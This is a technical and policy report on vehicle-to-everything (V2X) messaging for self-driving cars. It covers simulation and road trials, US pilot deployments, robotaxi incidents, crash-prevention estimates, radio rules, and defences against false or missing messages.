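The gain is probably an upper limit. The simulator calculated the "shared" plans with the same rules that moved the traffic, for vehicles up to 500 metres ahead, which is close to perfect knowledge. Constant speed is a crude forecast, so a learned predictor would probably have narrowed the gap. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026), which tested plans broadcast 20 times a second, also notes that a plan can become inaccurate once its sender replans.

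### Real cars at blocked junctions

Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *CooperDrive* that real-vehicle tests of shared data are still uncommon. At a Toyota research laboratory in California, they fitted two Toyota Sienna minivans with lidar and prototype vehicle-to-vehicle radios. They staged turns and crossings in an urban area, with blocked views at several junctions. One van sent its position and a list of detected objects to the other, which drove with its usual planning software.

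| Measure | Van alone | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to a predicted collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
| Braking needed to avoid a collision | 0.31 m/s² | 0.06 m/s² |
| Closest distance to the conflict area | 2.0 m | 4.1 m |
| Planning steps that broke a safety limit | 18% | 2% |

The messages needed 90 kilobits per second, and sensing through planning took 89 milliseconds on average. These results are strong evidence that object sharing can work on real radios and improve how a car drives. They are weaker evidence that it prevents crashes, because none occurred with or without messages. Braking at 0.31 metres per second squared is hardly noticeable, so the average test was not close to a crash. Qu and colleagues do not report how many runs they made, and one laboratory equipped both vans.

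### The missing cautious driver

At one T-junction, the Toyota van without messages detected the crossing vehicle only after it had entered the conflict area, and then the van stopped late and abruptly. The single-car versions of Coopernaut and CoSel also plan around what they have detected. None of the three systems has a rule for hidden space like the worst-case planner's, which would have slowed the car before the corner whether or not a hidden vehicle was there.

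A cautious car using only its own sensors would avoid many of the collisions that these studies count as prevented by V2X. Coopernaut still collided in 18% of left turns with sharing, and a car that crept forward until it could see might well have collided less often. Compared with such a car, messages would mainly save time, as they did in the simulated left turn of *Share the Unseen*.

Cars that receive messages still need to drive cautiously. A roadside unit can report a pedestrian standing behind a van, but not whether the pedestrian will step out. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car that is 12 metres from the crossing point when the pedestrian starts to move and a message is sent can stop in time only if it is travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) or less.

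Few people would buy a car that crawls past every parked van, and a car that stops unexpectedly may be hit from behind. In 19 of CoSel's 31 collisions with other road users in the V2Xverse test, the car was hit from behind or was stationary, though some of these may come from how the simulated drivers behave. A commercial self-driving car is probably more careful than the reckless baseline but less cautious than the worst-case planner. The collision reductions above are therefore best read as upper limits on what V2X would add to a careful car.

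### What European rating tests reward

Car-rating bodies could make carmakers prove the benefit on a test track. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) gives points for V2X, but only for warning the driver about local hazards such as roadworks, a broken-down vehicle or a wrong-way driver. A car that sends and receives these warnings through a mobile network alone can earn up to 2.5 points, and one that also uses direct radio can earn up to 3. Direct radio therefore adds at most half a point to the safe driving score, which is one of four stage scores, each out of 100. Carmakers themselves declare that they meet the communication standards.

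Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) has separate tests in which a child runs out or a cyclist rides out from behind an obstruction. The basic car-to-car crossing test is defined without one. These test definitions cover automatic braking, steering and warnings, and do not mention V2X messages.

V2X should matter most at intersections where structures block the view, which Cornec found to be the most significant blackspot among European crashes that V2X might affect. In *Local Hazards in the 2026 Euro NCAP protocol*, the European industry group C2C-CC presents driver assistance as the next step for direct V2X after hazard warnings.

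## Public roads: pilots, robotaxi incidents and crash estimates

Since 2012, trials funded by the U.S. Department of Transportation (USDOT) have put V2X radios in several thousand ordinary vehicles on American public roads. Nearly all had human drivers, and the software warned them with a light or a sound. The trials are good evidence on whether the messages work in real traffic, but weaker evidence on self-driving cars, which have no driver to warn and already have sensors covering every direction.

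### False alarms in Ann Arbor

The Safety Pilot Model Deployment began in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in August 2012. It cost more than $50 million and covered over 2,800 vehicles and 29 roadside sites, according to USDOT. Most of the vehicles could not warn their drivers because they carried only a device for broadcasting status messages. A USDOT presentation lists 2,362 of these vehicles and 64 cars with a fully built-in system.

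Nodine, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*, studied 127 people who drove the built-in cars for six months each, and 293 who used a portable device in their own cars for a year. They used video to check where the other vehicle was when the built-in system warned of an imminent crash:

| Warning about | Alerts for a plausible threat | Most common error |
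|---|---|---|
| A vehicle ahead | About 33% | The other vehicle was not in the car's path |
| Cross traffic, first six months | At most 39% | The other vehicle was on a motorway ramp or overpass |
| Cross traffic, after a software update | About 72% | The two paths would not have crossed |
| A vehicle in the next lane | About 27% | The other vehicle was in the same lane |

In the speech *US Department of Transportation’s Vehicle-To-Everything (V2x) Communications Summit*, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, stressed that the trial had no missed forward-collision alerts in nearly 400 rear-end crash scenarios. But a system that also warns about vehicles in other lanes will naturally miss few vehicles ahead.

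Only 10% of the alerts for stopped vehicles were for a vehicle in the car's path, compared with 40% of the alerts for moving vehicles. Nodine and colleagues think this is because alerts for stopped vehicles came from further away, where the software was worse at placing the other vehicle in a lane. A self-driving car could check such an alert against its own cameras and lidar unless the other vehicle was hidden, in which case it would depend on the quality of the position in the message and on its own map.

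The cross-traffic warning is the most relevant to hidden vehicles, and it improved most. On a flat map, a car on a bridge looks as if it is about to cross the road below. Software changes, mainly for such cases, cut false alerts from 61% to 6%. A further 22% were for vehicles that were actually at the intersection but posed no threat, such as one approaching from the right while the driver was turning right. A trajectory predictor should handle these cases better than a simple warning rule because it forecasts both vehicles' paths.

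### New York, Tampa and Wyoming

In 2015, USDOT chose three more sites and gave them $45 million between them. USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024) reports these results:

| Site | Vehicles | Measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| New York | About 3,000 city vehicles and 12 buses | Red-light warnings cut red-light running by 41%. Lane-change warnings cut unsafe lane changes by 46%. |
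| Tampa | About 1,000 cars, 7 buses and 8 streetcars | The system correctly warned 14 drivers who were about to enter a road the wrong way. |
| Wyoming | About 325 trucks, snowploughs and patrol cars | Half of the drivers slowed after a roadworks or winter-weather warning. |

New York's red-light warning uses SPaT and MAP messages. Its 41% reduction comes from human drivers who were about to miss or ignore a light. A self-driving car that can see the light clearly should not need the warning, but it would benefit if fewer drivers on the cross street ran red lights.

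All three sites had problems that would also affect a self-driving car. In New York, tall buildings interfered with satellite positioning. The American standard requires a vehicle that loses its satellite fix to stop sending status messages, so messages could cut out where buildings hide vehicles from one another. The suppliers added motion sensors, map matching and position fixes from roadside units. In Tampa, an amateur radio operator's signal made the V2X radios treat the channel as busy, which cut data uploads by up to half. In Wyoming, a truck's trailer blocked the signal from an antenna on the cab roof, so engineers moved the antennas to the side mirrors.

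### Why the trials could not count prevented crashes

USDOT's list of findings includes changes in driver behaviour but no count of crashes prevented. Automotive Fleet's *Tampa Pilot Project Proves Safety Value of Connected Vehicle Technologies* (2022) reports the Tampa organisers' figure of 21 "potential" pedestrian crashes prevented, out of 150,000 interactions and more than 22,000 warnings. Such a figure depends on a judgement about what the driver would have done without the warning. According to ITS Digest's *Keeping the Green Wave Going*, Tampa's early lessons concerned the limited number of vehicles and the accuracy of satellite positioning, among other subjects.

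A rough calculation shows how much fleet size matters. Figures in the *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016) by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) imply about 3.4 million crashes a year between light vehicles, of which there are about 245 million. If each crash involves two light vehicles, each vehicle has one about every 36 years on average, and a fleet of 3,000 has about 83 a year.

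If 5% of the traffic around that fleet also had radios, about four of the 83 cases would involve another equipped vehicle. If that vehicle belongs to the same fleet, each crash is counted twice, so there are only about two such crashes a year. NHTSA expected warnings between vehicles to prevent at most 18% of crashes of this kind, so the fleet would avoid about one crash every three years. Chance alone would move the yearly total of 83 up or down by about nine.

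Warnings from traffic signals do not depend on the other vehicle having a radio, so a trial of this size can detect their effects more easily. Red-light running is common enough to measure in a year or two, but the crashes it causes are rare. The New York result is good evidence that drivers changed their behaviour, but it cannot show how much crashes fell.

### Self-driving cars that report to the signals

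A 2020 trial in Pittsburgh used self-driving cars, but the data flowed mainly from the cars to the traffic lights. *Argo AI self-driving cars help slash city travel times in V2X trial* (James, 2021) describes how 15 test cars from Argo AI, a developer that has since closed, sent their routes, positions and speeds to a signal-control system called Surtrac through a cloud service rather than by direct radio. Surtrac normally estimates approaching traffic from roadside sensors. With the cars' planned routes, it could schedule green lights to match their arrival.

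The cars' delay at red lights fell by 40%, which measures how well the signals adapted to the cars rather than how well the cars predicted other traffic. James gives no figure for the effect on other drivers, who might have waited longer at some lights. Argo AI also said that a connected signal could send the colour of a light blocked from a car's view, but James reports no measurements of how often that happened or how the cars used the data.

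China has equipped much larger areas. The autonomous-driving demonstration zone around Yizhuang, a development area in south-eastern Beijing, covered 329 intersections over 60 square kilometres in its second phase, and the city then began extending it to about 600 square kilometres. In 2024, five Chinese ministries chose 20 cities and groups of cities for pilots of "vehicle-road-cloud integration", to run until 2026. Several companies operate robotaxis in Yizhuang, so it is one of the few places where driverless cars regularly pass through connected intersections. But the number of connected intersections does not show whether the robotaxis use roadside data in their forecasts, or whether they crash less often because of it.

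### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark signals with their hazard lights blinking, or halted in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to steer around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm the choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the blackout produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the slow answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)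 reports that the remote worker advises the car on the safest action rather than driving it, and that the car typically then proceeds.

A backlog of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 120. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 6 minutes to reach the front of the queue. If the waiting cars block other robotaxis at the next dark signal, the blocked cars may send requests too.

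When a traffic light loses power, a roadside unit on the same supply stops broadcasting too, so the most a car could learn from a dead signal over V2X is that its messages are missing. A signal with a backup battery could switch to flashing red and broadcast that state, but the car's cameras could also see the flashing light. If the car's map lists the intersection as one that normally sends SPaT messages and its cameras see unlit lamps, the missing messages are further evidence of a power failure. The evidence is stronger if several neighbouring intersections have also stopped broadcasting.

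A city or power company could provide this information more directly by telling fleets which districts had lost power. Waymo is taking a similar approach, giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. An ordinary mobile connection can carry this information if the mobile network still has power.

Messages between cars might also have helped to clear blocked streets. According to a legal commentary at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. Cars from one company could coordinate this through its servers, but V2X would be useful if the blocked cars belonged to different companies. V2X would not have settled whose turn it was among the human drivers, since very few of their cars had V2X radios.

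### A hidden fire engine and a mistaken instruction

On 17 August 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, entered a San Francisco intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past traffic at a red light. Cruise said that buildings hid the cross street until vehicles were very close to the intersection. Its car recognised the engine soon after it came into view and braked, but too late. The passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise described as not severe.

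A message might well have prevented this crash. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier examples, a car travelling at 11 metres per second (40 km/h) needs about 21 metres to stop, so it needs a warning about 2 seconds before it reaches the engine's path. The engine could have sent this warning in a status message if the signal got past the buildings, and a roadside unit at the intersection could have relayed it.

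The fire engine could also have sent the traffic signal a request to change in its favour. The robotaxi would then have faced a red light that its own cameras could see, so it would not have needed a radio. This is easier to arrange than equipping every car, because a city owns both its fire engines and its signals.

In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco entered an intersection on red because a remote worker wrongly told it to proceed. A moped rider who was starting to cross lost control and fell, but the two vehicles did not touch. A SPaT message would have given the car's software a reason to reject the instruction, but so would a clear camera view of the light, if the designers let the car overrule the worker. The message would have made a difference only if the cameras could not read the light, or if the designers trusted the broadcast more than the cameras.

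These incidents were rare events in large fleets, too few to show how often V2X would help, but they do indicate where it might. In the fire-engine crash, the car lacked information that a V2X message could have carried. In the blackout and the red-light case, the main weakness was in how the car and the remote staff made decisions.

### Where the figure of 595,000 crashes comes from

Supporters of V2X often cite estimates of nearly 600,000 crashes prevented a year in the United States. The figure of up to 595,000 probably comes from NHTSA's 2016 analysis, which it wrote to support a proposed rule that would have required V2V radios in all new light vehicles. It estimated how many crashes two driver warnings would prevent, one about cross traffic and one about oncoming vehicles during a left turn. The range for 2050 is 424,901 to 594,569:

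| Year | Vehicles with radios | Vehicles with both warnings | Crashes prevented in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27.4% | 5.2% | 10,094–13,763 |
| 2030 | 55.8% | 33.7% | 107,120–147,615 |
| 2040 | 90.8% | 81.2% | 349,914–487,561 |
| 2050 | 98.6% | 96.8% | 424,901–594,569 |

The estimate assumes that half of new vehicles would have radios in 2021 and all would from 2023. It also assumes carmakers would add the warnings voluntarily and include them in every new vehicle by 2028. Even on this schedule, the 2025 benefit would have been only about 2% of the 2050 benefit, because a warning needs radios in both vehicles.

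This estimate is easy to confuse with an earlier one from NHTSA's 2014 report on the same technology. USDOT quotes the earlier estimate as up to 592,000 crashes prevented and 1,083 lives saved a year. The low end of the range was 25,000 crashes, so the result depended heavily on the assumptions used.

NHTSA had no crash records for vehicles with V2V warnings, because none were on sale. It estimated the effect of the cross-traffic warning in four steps:

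1. It put 144 people in a driving simulator and had them approach an intersection at 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second). A stationary truck hid a vehicle coming from the side, which would hit them in 3.3 seconds if they did nothing. Half of the drivers received a warning.
2. It fed their reaction times and braking into a computer model that simulated many near-crashes, with speeds and other conditions drawn at random.
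3. It compared the crash rate with the warning, p<sub>t</sub>, to the rate without it, p<sub>c</sub>. The effectiveness is E = 1 − p<sub>t</sub>/p<sub>c</sub>. If the warning cut the rate from 30% to 15%, for example, the effectiveness would be 50%.
4. It weighted the results by how often each combination of speeds occurs in real crashes.

The final estimate was that the warning would prevent 43–56% of the intersection crashes it was designed for. The lower end assumes that it would not work when both vehicles were moving below 25 miles per hour. NHTSA checked the model against recorder data from 50 real crashes and found a good match. This supports the way the model represents crashes, but not its assumption that drivers on the road would respond to a warning as they did in the simulator. A driver who has had several false alarms, like those in Ann Arbor, may react more slowly or ignore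 the alert.

### Why the estimate does not carry over to self-driving cars

NHTSA's estimate compares human drivers who get a warning with those who do not. It includes crashes in which the driver's view was blocked and crashes in which the driver was looking elsewhere. A self-driving car watches all directions at once, so it should avoid many of the crashes caused by looking elsewhere without a V2X message. The estimate does not separate the two groups, so it cannot show how many crashes V2X would prevent for self-driving cars.

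Other differences increase the benefit. A computer can react faster than a person, so each warning is more useful. In the simulator scenario, the car was about 66 metres from the collision point when the danger began. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has to brake at about 5.6 metres per second squared to stop in time, while a self-driving car that takes 0.5 seconds needs to brake at only 3.6. The self-driving car can also act on every message, even one that only slightly changes the probability of a hidden vehicle.

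NHTSA also counted only V2V warnings based on status messages. It left out sensor-sharing messages and traffic-light data, which could be more useful than those warnings to a self-driving car while few vehicles have radios.

The estimate differs from real roads most in the number of equipped vehicles. NHTSA assumed that a mandate would equip nearly every car by 2050, but the mandate never took effect. Multiplying 595,000 by the share of vehicles that drive themselves would therefore give a meaningless number. A useful estimate would start from the crashes that self-driving fleets have, identify those in which a blocked view delayed the car's response, and check whether a nearby vehicle or roadside unit could have reported the hazard in time.

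### Radio rules and the missing mandate

NHTSA proposed the mandate in January 2017 and received 492 comments. Most organisations supported it, while most individual commenters had concerns about privacy, security or the health effects of radio waves. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023, saying that a competing radio, C-V2X, had emerged and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio use, had changed the rules for the V2X band (Federal Register, 2023). NHTSA said V2X still held great promise for safety, but that it would need significant further analysis before deciding whether a standard was appropriate.

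The FCC set aside 75 megahertz for vehicle communication in 1999. In 2020, it gave 45 of them to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices and kept 30 for V2X. According to the FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), it judged that the services planned for DSRC had not appeared in 20 years and that other technologies could provide many of the safety features. The 2024 order also set the technical rules for C-V2X and a two-year transition from DSRC.

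That transition ends on 14 December 2026, when the FCC will delete all remaining DSRC roadside units from its licences. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) describes DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse" and counts 124 active licensees, some of which may never have registered a unit. The change still makes the radios from the American pilots obsolete, and Wyoming's programme has already run a further phase to replace its DSRC devices with C-V2X. The pilots' lessons about positioning and false alarms continue to apply, because C-V2X carries the same status messages.

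USDOT's national plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, has no mandate or dedicated funding. RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* lists its targets for 2028:

- V2X on 20% of the national highway system
- V2X at 25% of the signalised intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas
- Two carmakers committed to building vehicles with V2X radios by the 2028 model year

The plan aims for nationwide deployment by 2036. Because it targets only two carmakers, self-driving cars in the United States will probably meet few private cars with radios this decade. Carmakers made a much larger pledge in 2020, before the FCC cut the band, promising to put at least five million V2X devices in vehicles and infrastructure within five years.

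Traffic signals and public fleets are likely to get V2X equipment before most private cars do. One federal grant of $19.6 million is for 750 physical or virtual roadside units around Phoenix, Arizona, but only about 400 vehicle units, for buses, emergency vehicles and freight. This order suits self-driving cars, which can use SPaT messages and roadside sensor reports even if no other private car has a radio.

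Europe has more equipped cars but no mandate either. In 2019, EU governments blocked a European Commission rule that would have made the Wi-Fi-based radio the common basis for early services. Carmakers have sold more than 2 million cars with that radio, which is still less than 1% of the roughly 250 million cars in the EU. If those cars were spread evenly, fewer than 1 in 100 hidden cars would send messages to an equipped self-driving car. The Chinese pilots rely on C-V2X and put more of the equipment at the roadside.

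### What the companies say

Argo AI gave the clearest account of a position that fits the present state of deployment, that V2X is desirable but not required. Its cars did not need V2X to drive safely, and it was developing them to work without it, but its technology chief, Brett Browning, said on the company's blog, "we would like to see V2X in the future". James reports that Argo AI wanted to find out whether connected infrastructure data could improve its maps and predictions, and that it described its main backers, Ford and Volkswagen, as big supporters of such infrastructure.

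Waymo did not mention V2X in its account of the blackout, although traffic signals were central to it. It said that it designs its cars for the world as it is, "including when infrastructure fails". Such a car can still use V2X messages where they exist, but its makers cannot assume they will be available. Tesla was a partner in Fremont's 2019 proposal to send SPaT data to automated cars, which is evidence that it was interested in a test, but not that it had decided to use V2X in its products.

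Baidu, the Chinese company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, has gone furthest in exploring the use of roadside data. In 2021, it presented Apollo Air, a system in which a car drives itself using only data from roadside sensors, with its own cameras and lidar switched off. Baidu described the system as a way to test how good roadside data could become, and its robotaxis still carry their own sensors. Baidu's interest fits the Chinese programme, in which cities pay for much of the roadside equipment. An American operator that wanted the same data would first have to persuade each city to install the equipment.

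## False, wrong and missing messages

Most of the tests so far assumed that each message was roughly correct. On a real road, a message can contain an honest error, such as a bad position fix, or a deliberate lie, or it can fail to arrive. A receiving car often cannot tell an error from a lie, and the industry treats the two together. *5GAA Misbehaviour Detection*, a summary of a white paper by the industry association 5GAA, defines misbehaviour as sending incorrect data, whether deliberately or by accident.

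### Honest errors

Satellite positions in V2X messages can be wrong by metres, and the error changes over time, according to *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026). Mohammadisarab and colleagues simulated motorway traffic in which each sender had a position error with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The ego car's software created about one ghost vehicle in each 50-metre band of distance, where the traffic density implies about six real ones. Adding sensor noise raised this to about four ghosts. Sharing still increased the proportion of nearby vehicles that the car placed correctly from 50% to about 75%.

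A wrong signal map, like the one testers found at a Utah intersection, affects every car that receives it. Cars could not detect the mistake by comparing messages, because they all receive the same ones from the roadside unit. A camera could reveal it, but only with a clear view of the lamp. Road agencies therefore need to test each intersection before cars use its messages. In 2017, the carmakers' research partnership CAMP worked on a way to do this, and its *V2I SA Task 15 Interim Report* (2019) describes checks on whether an intersection's broadcasts can support a red-light warning.

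### When signal messages stop arriving

In *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact...*, Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026) simulated a road in South Carolina where self-driving cars relied on SPaT messages to decide whether to stop. In some runs, an attacker flooded the cars' radios with junk messages at one intersection.

Delivery was poor even without the attacker. When 10% of vehicles were connected, 61% of SPaT messages arrived. At 90%, only 26% did, because the cars' own messages crowded the channel. The flood cut that 26% to about 18%. The simulated cars treated the signal data as lost after half a second without a message, or five missed broadcasts in a row. If losses are independent, the chance of missing any five given broadcasts is about 1% at 61% delivery, 22% at 26% and 37% at 18%. Bello and colleagues caution that their radio model still needs checking against field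 measurements.

The cars' response mattered more. The flood raised red-light running by 68% when they kept driving on their own sensors. When they made a controlled stop, the rise was 12%, which was not statistically significant, although hard braking at the intersection rose by 18%. The cars that kept driving ran red lights because the model included no camera reading of the lamp. A real car with a clear view would stop, so the result applies to a car that depends on the message and keeps driving without it.

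### What a signature proves

V2X radios sign their messages so that receivers can reject outsiders. The American arrangement is the Security Credential Management System, and it works in four steps:

1. An authority enrols a vehicle and issues it a set of short-lived certificates. Each one contains a public key, and the vehicle keeps the matching private key.
2. The vehicle uses the private key to compute a signature for each message.
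3. The receiver uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message, and confirms that the certificate is genuine and has not expired.
4. The receiver checks the time stamp, which exposes an old message that someone has recorded and sent again.

The certificates are pseudonyms that do not name the vehicle, and the vehicle switches between them so that a listener cannot easily follow it across a city. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) presents this design, which divides the work of issuing certificates among several organisations to protect privacy from insiders.

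A valid signature proves that the holder of a valid certificate sent exactly this message, but not that its content is true. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a compromised car, or one with tampered sensors, can broadcast a false position that passes every cryptographic check. An uncompromised car with a bad satellite fix can do the same.

Authorities can revoke the certificates of a car that sends false data, but someone has to detect the false data first. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies how American systems should report suspicious messages, and ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2023) covers reports to a central authority in Europe. The authority then has to tell every other car which certificates it has revoked. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity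 Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual method, distributing lists of revoked certificates, as impractical for moving vehicles because the updates are frequent and large. North America also lacks a common published policy for certificates, according to 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments*, while the European Union sets one centrally. A dishonest sender may therefore keep a valid certificate for some time, so the receiving car has to judge the content of its messages.

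### Checking the content

The simplest check is whether a message is physically plausible. At ten messages a second, a car travelling at 14 metres per second moves 1.4 metres between messages. If its reported position jumps 10 metres, the position or the speed must be wrong. In *VASP*, Ansari, Petit and colleagues (2023) call signatures the first line of defence and such local checks the second. They built 68 kinds of false status message to test these checks. Plausibility checks catch faulty receivers and crude fakes, but not an invented vehicle that moves smoothly along a lane at the speed limit.

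The car can also compare the message with other evidence. In *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), each car looks for a group of senders whose data agree with its own perception and excludes the others. *CATS* (2025) describes a system that checks the signature, then checks a trust score stored in the sender's certificate, and then compares the data from trusted senders and rejects the minority view. If one person controls two of three senders and sends the same false data from both, the majority will be wrong.

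These comparisons need more than one view of the same place, but a message about a hidden vehicle is valuable because the ego car cannot see that vehicle. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) calls this problem "verification asymmetry". A false object in the ego car's blind spot looks like the information that sharing is supposed to provide. Ansari and colleagues judge that a fake vehicle suddenly appearing in front of a car is easy to expose, because the victim can see that nothing is there. The victim cannot make that check when the fake vehicle is reported behind a building.

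The onlooker formula from the section on hidden vehicles gives a rough estimate of how often another vehicle could contradict a lie about a hidden spot. Suppose five vehicles can see the spot and one of them lies about it. If 20% of vehicles have radios, the chance that at least one of the other four can contradict the lie is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The chance is 19% if 5% of vehicles have radios and 94% if half do. Such lies are therefore hardest to catch early in deployment, when few vehicles have radios.

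### Fabricated data in shared perception

Zhang, Jin and colleagues measured how often such false messages succeed in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023), presented at USENIX Security in 2024. They simulated scenes with three to five connected cars, including one attacker and one victim. The attacker was a legitimate participant, so signatures would not have stopped it. In 300 scenes it tried to make the victim detect a vehicle that did not exist, and in another 300 it tried to make the victim miss a real one, always within 30 metres.

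As a defence, each honest car also shared a map of about 10 kilobytes that marked the surrounding ground as free, occupied or unknown. Software raised an alarm if a detected vehicle stood on ground marked free, or if the victim had detected nothing on ground marked occupied.

| What the cars share | Attacker's goal | Attack succeeded | Defence caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar data | Add a fake vehicle | 86.0% | 83.8% |
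| Raw lidar data | Hide a real vehicle | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| Features | Add a fake vehicle | 90.0% | 83.4% |
| Features | Hide a real vehicle | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| Object lists | Add a fake vehicle | 98.7% | 80.8% |
| Object lists | Hide a real vehicle | 0.3% | Not tested |

The last column counts all attempts, including failed ones. Dividing the results for raw data and features by the number of successful attacks gives about 92%, which probably explains the 91.5% in the paper's summary.

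When cars shared object lists, attackers nearly always succeeded in adding a fake vehicle but almost never in hiding a real one. The victim combines the lists it receives, so a real vehicle stays in the result as long as one honest car reports it.

The defence works only if at least one honest car can see the place in question. In these scenes, the honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim, so the detection rates don't apply to a corner that no honest car can see.

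Zhang, Jin and colleagues also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, and ran the attacks on that data with Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one case, the victim car was turning right and the attack created a fake vehicle on a crossing path in 76% of the frames over 5 seconds. Apollo stopped the car to give way. The fake vehicle was in the victim's blind spot, but the defence exposed it because a third car could see that the place was empty. In another case, the attack hid a vehicle approaching from behind as the victim pulled out, and Apollo reported a collision. The victim's own lidar still detected the vehicle, so the defence raised an alarm 2.1 seconds before impact.

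Newer attacks are harder to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, tested feature-sharing systems with an attack that moves the apparent position of a real vehicle by no more than half a metre per frame. Existing defences caught fewer than 13% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The shifts grew as they passed through the victim's software, causing an error of about 1.4 metres in the vehicle's track and then 3 to 5 metres in its predicted trajectory. A car driving straight ahead in the next lane could appear to be about to cut in.

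The researchers' own defence examines the shared data around each nearby vehicle instead of the whole scene. It detected 58–84% of the attacks in simulated data but only 49–53% in real recordings. They also ran the attack in the CARLA simulator, where the attacked car reacted to what it perceived. The car braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs, losing 11.7 km/h on average within a second. In 4 of 10 other runs, it braked late for a stopped vehicle that stuck out into its lane. The defence raised an alarm in all 22 runs.

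This attack shifted vehicles close to the victim, mostly where its own sensors could detect them. A car that ignored shared data wherever its own view was good enough would resist the attack, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably without also losing hidden objects. They consider false data about blind spots less dangerous because hidden places tend to be far away. In one of their examples, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. That distance gives less protection at a blocked corner, where cross traffic at 14 metres per second covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds.

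### Lies that speed a car up or slow it down

False data is most dangerous when it makes a car go faster. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a simulated platoon, a line of cars that use radio messages to follow one another closely. When false messages made the gap ahead of the fifth car look larger, the car sped up and hit the fourth. When they made the cars ahead seem to move at a tenth of their real speed, the fifth car slowed down, and the car behind it took 3.87 seconds longer to finish a 75-second trip.

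*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes simulations in which a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second (166 km/h). Another car acted on the report, accelerated from near standstill and hit the stationary car at 6.6 metres per second. The tests with false speeds produced 17 collisions linked to the attack. A plausibility check or the second car's own radar should have exposed the false speed, so the result mainly shows what happens when software acts on messages without checking them.

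A false traffic-light message could have the same effect. *SECREDAS* (2023) describes a scenario in which a hacked intersection sends every approach a message that its light is green. The defence compares the SPaT and MAP messages and raises an alarm when conflicting movements both have green. But this check would miss a false message that gives green to one street and red to the other when the real lamps show the opposite. To detect that, the car would need to see the lamp or the cross traffic, and V2X is most useful when something blocks that view.

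### How far a car should rely on messages

One side in the V2X debate argues that a self-driving car has to be safe without messages, since most vehicles have no V2X radio and messages can be late, missing or false. Argo AI and Waymo designed their cars on that basis. This side concludes that messages can add little to a car that is already safe without them.

The other side replies that "safe" means an acceptable risk, not zero risk, and that extra evidence can lower the remaining risk. The Cruise robotaxi that hit a fire engine in San Francisco is an example of that risk. If a car crashes once in every 10 million intersections where its view is blocked, and messages would prevent 30% of those crashes, the rate falls to 0.7 in 10 million, provided the car otherwise drives as before.

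If the designers let the car drive faster because it receives messages, its safety depends on those messages. In the earlier example of a blocked corner, a report of a clear street let the car hold 10 metres per second instead of slowing to 2.9, which saved 2.5 seconds. Suppose a vehicle is on a collision course there on one approach in 100, and the designers count a crash as equal to 100,000 such delays. The report is then worth using only if it misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those vehicles. This limit has to cover detector errors, old data and deliberately false messages together. A roadside camera that misses one vehicle in 100 exceeds the limit tenfold, even without an attacker.

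The first side is therefore right about messages that replace caution, and the second is right about messages that add warnings.

### A rule that lets messages add caution only

A simple rule follows from this. A message may make the car more careful than its own sensors would, but never less. The software could plan twice, once with its own sensor data and once with the messages included, and carry out the more careful plan. For speed, this means:

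v = min(v<sub>own</sub>, v<sub>messages</sub>)

A false or missing message then cannot make the car go faster than it would with its radio off. If SPaT messages stop, the car uses a speed that is safe without them.

| Message | What the car still gains | What the car gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a blocked light | It prepares to stop for a red | It does not drive on because of a reported green |
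| Countdown | It slows early when a green is about to end | It does not count on a green lasting |
| Report on a hidden side street | It gives way to an approaching vehicle | It still slows when the report is "clear" |
| Light state for oncoming traffic | It expects a driver with a green arrow to turn | It does not assume that a driver with a red will stop |

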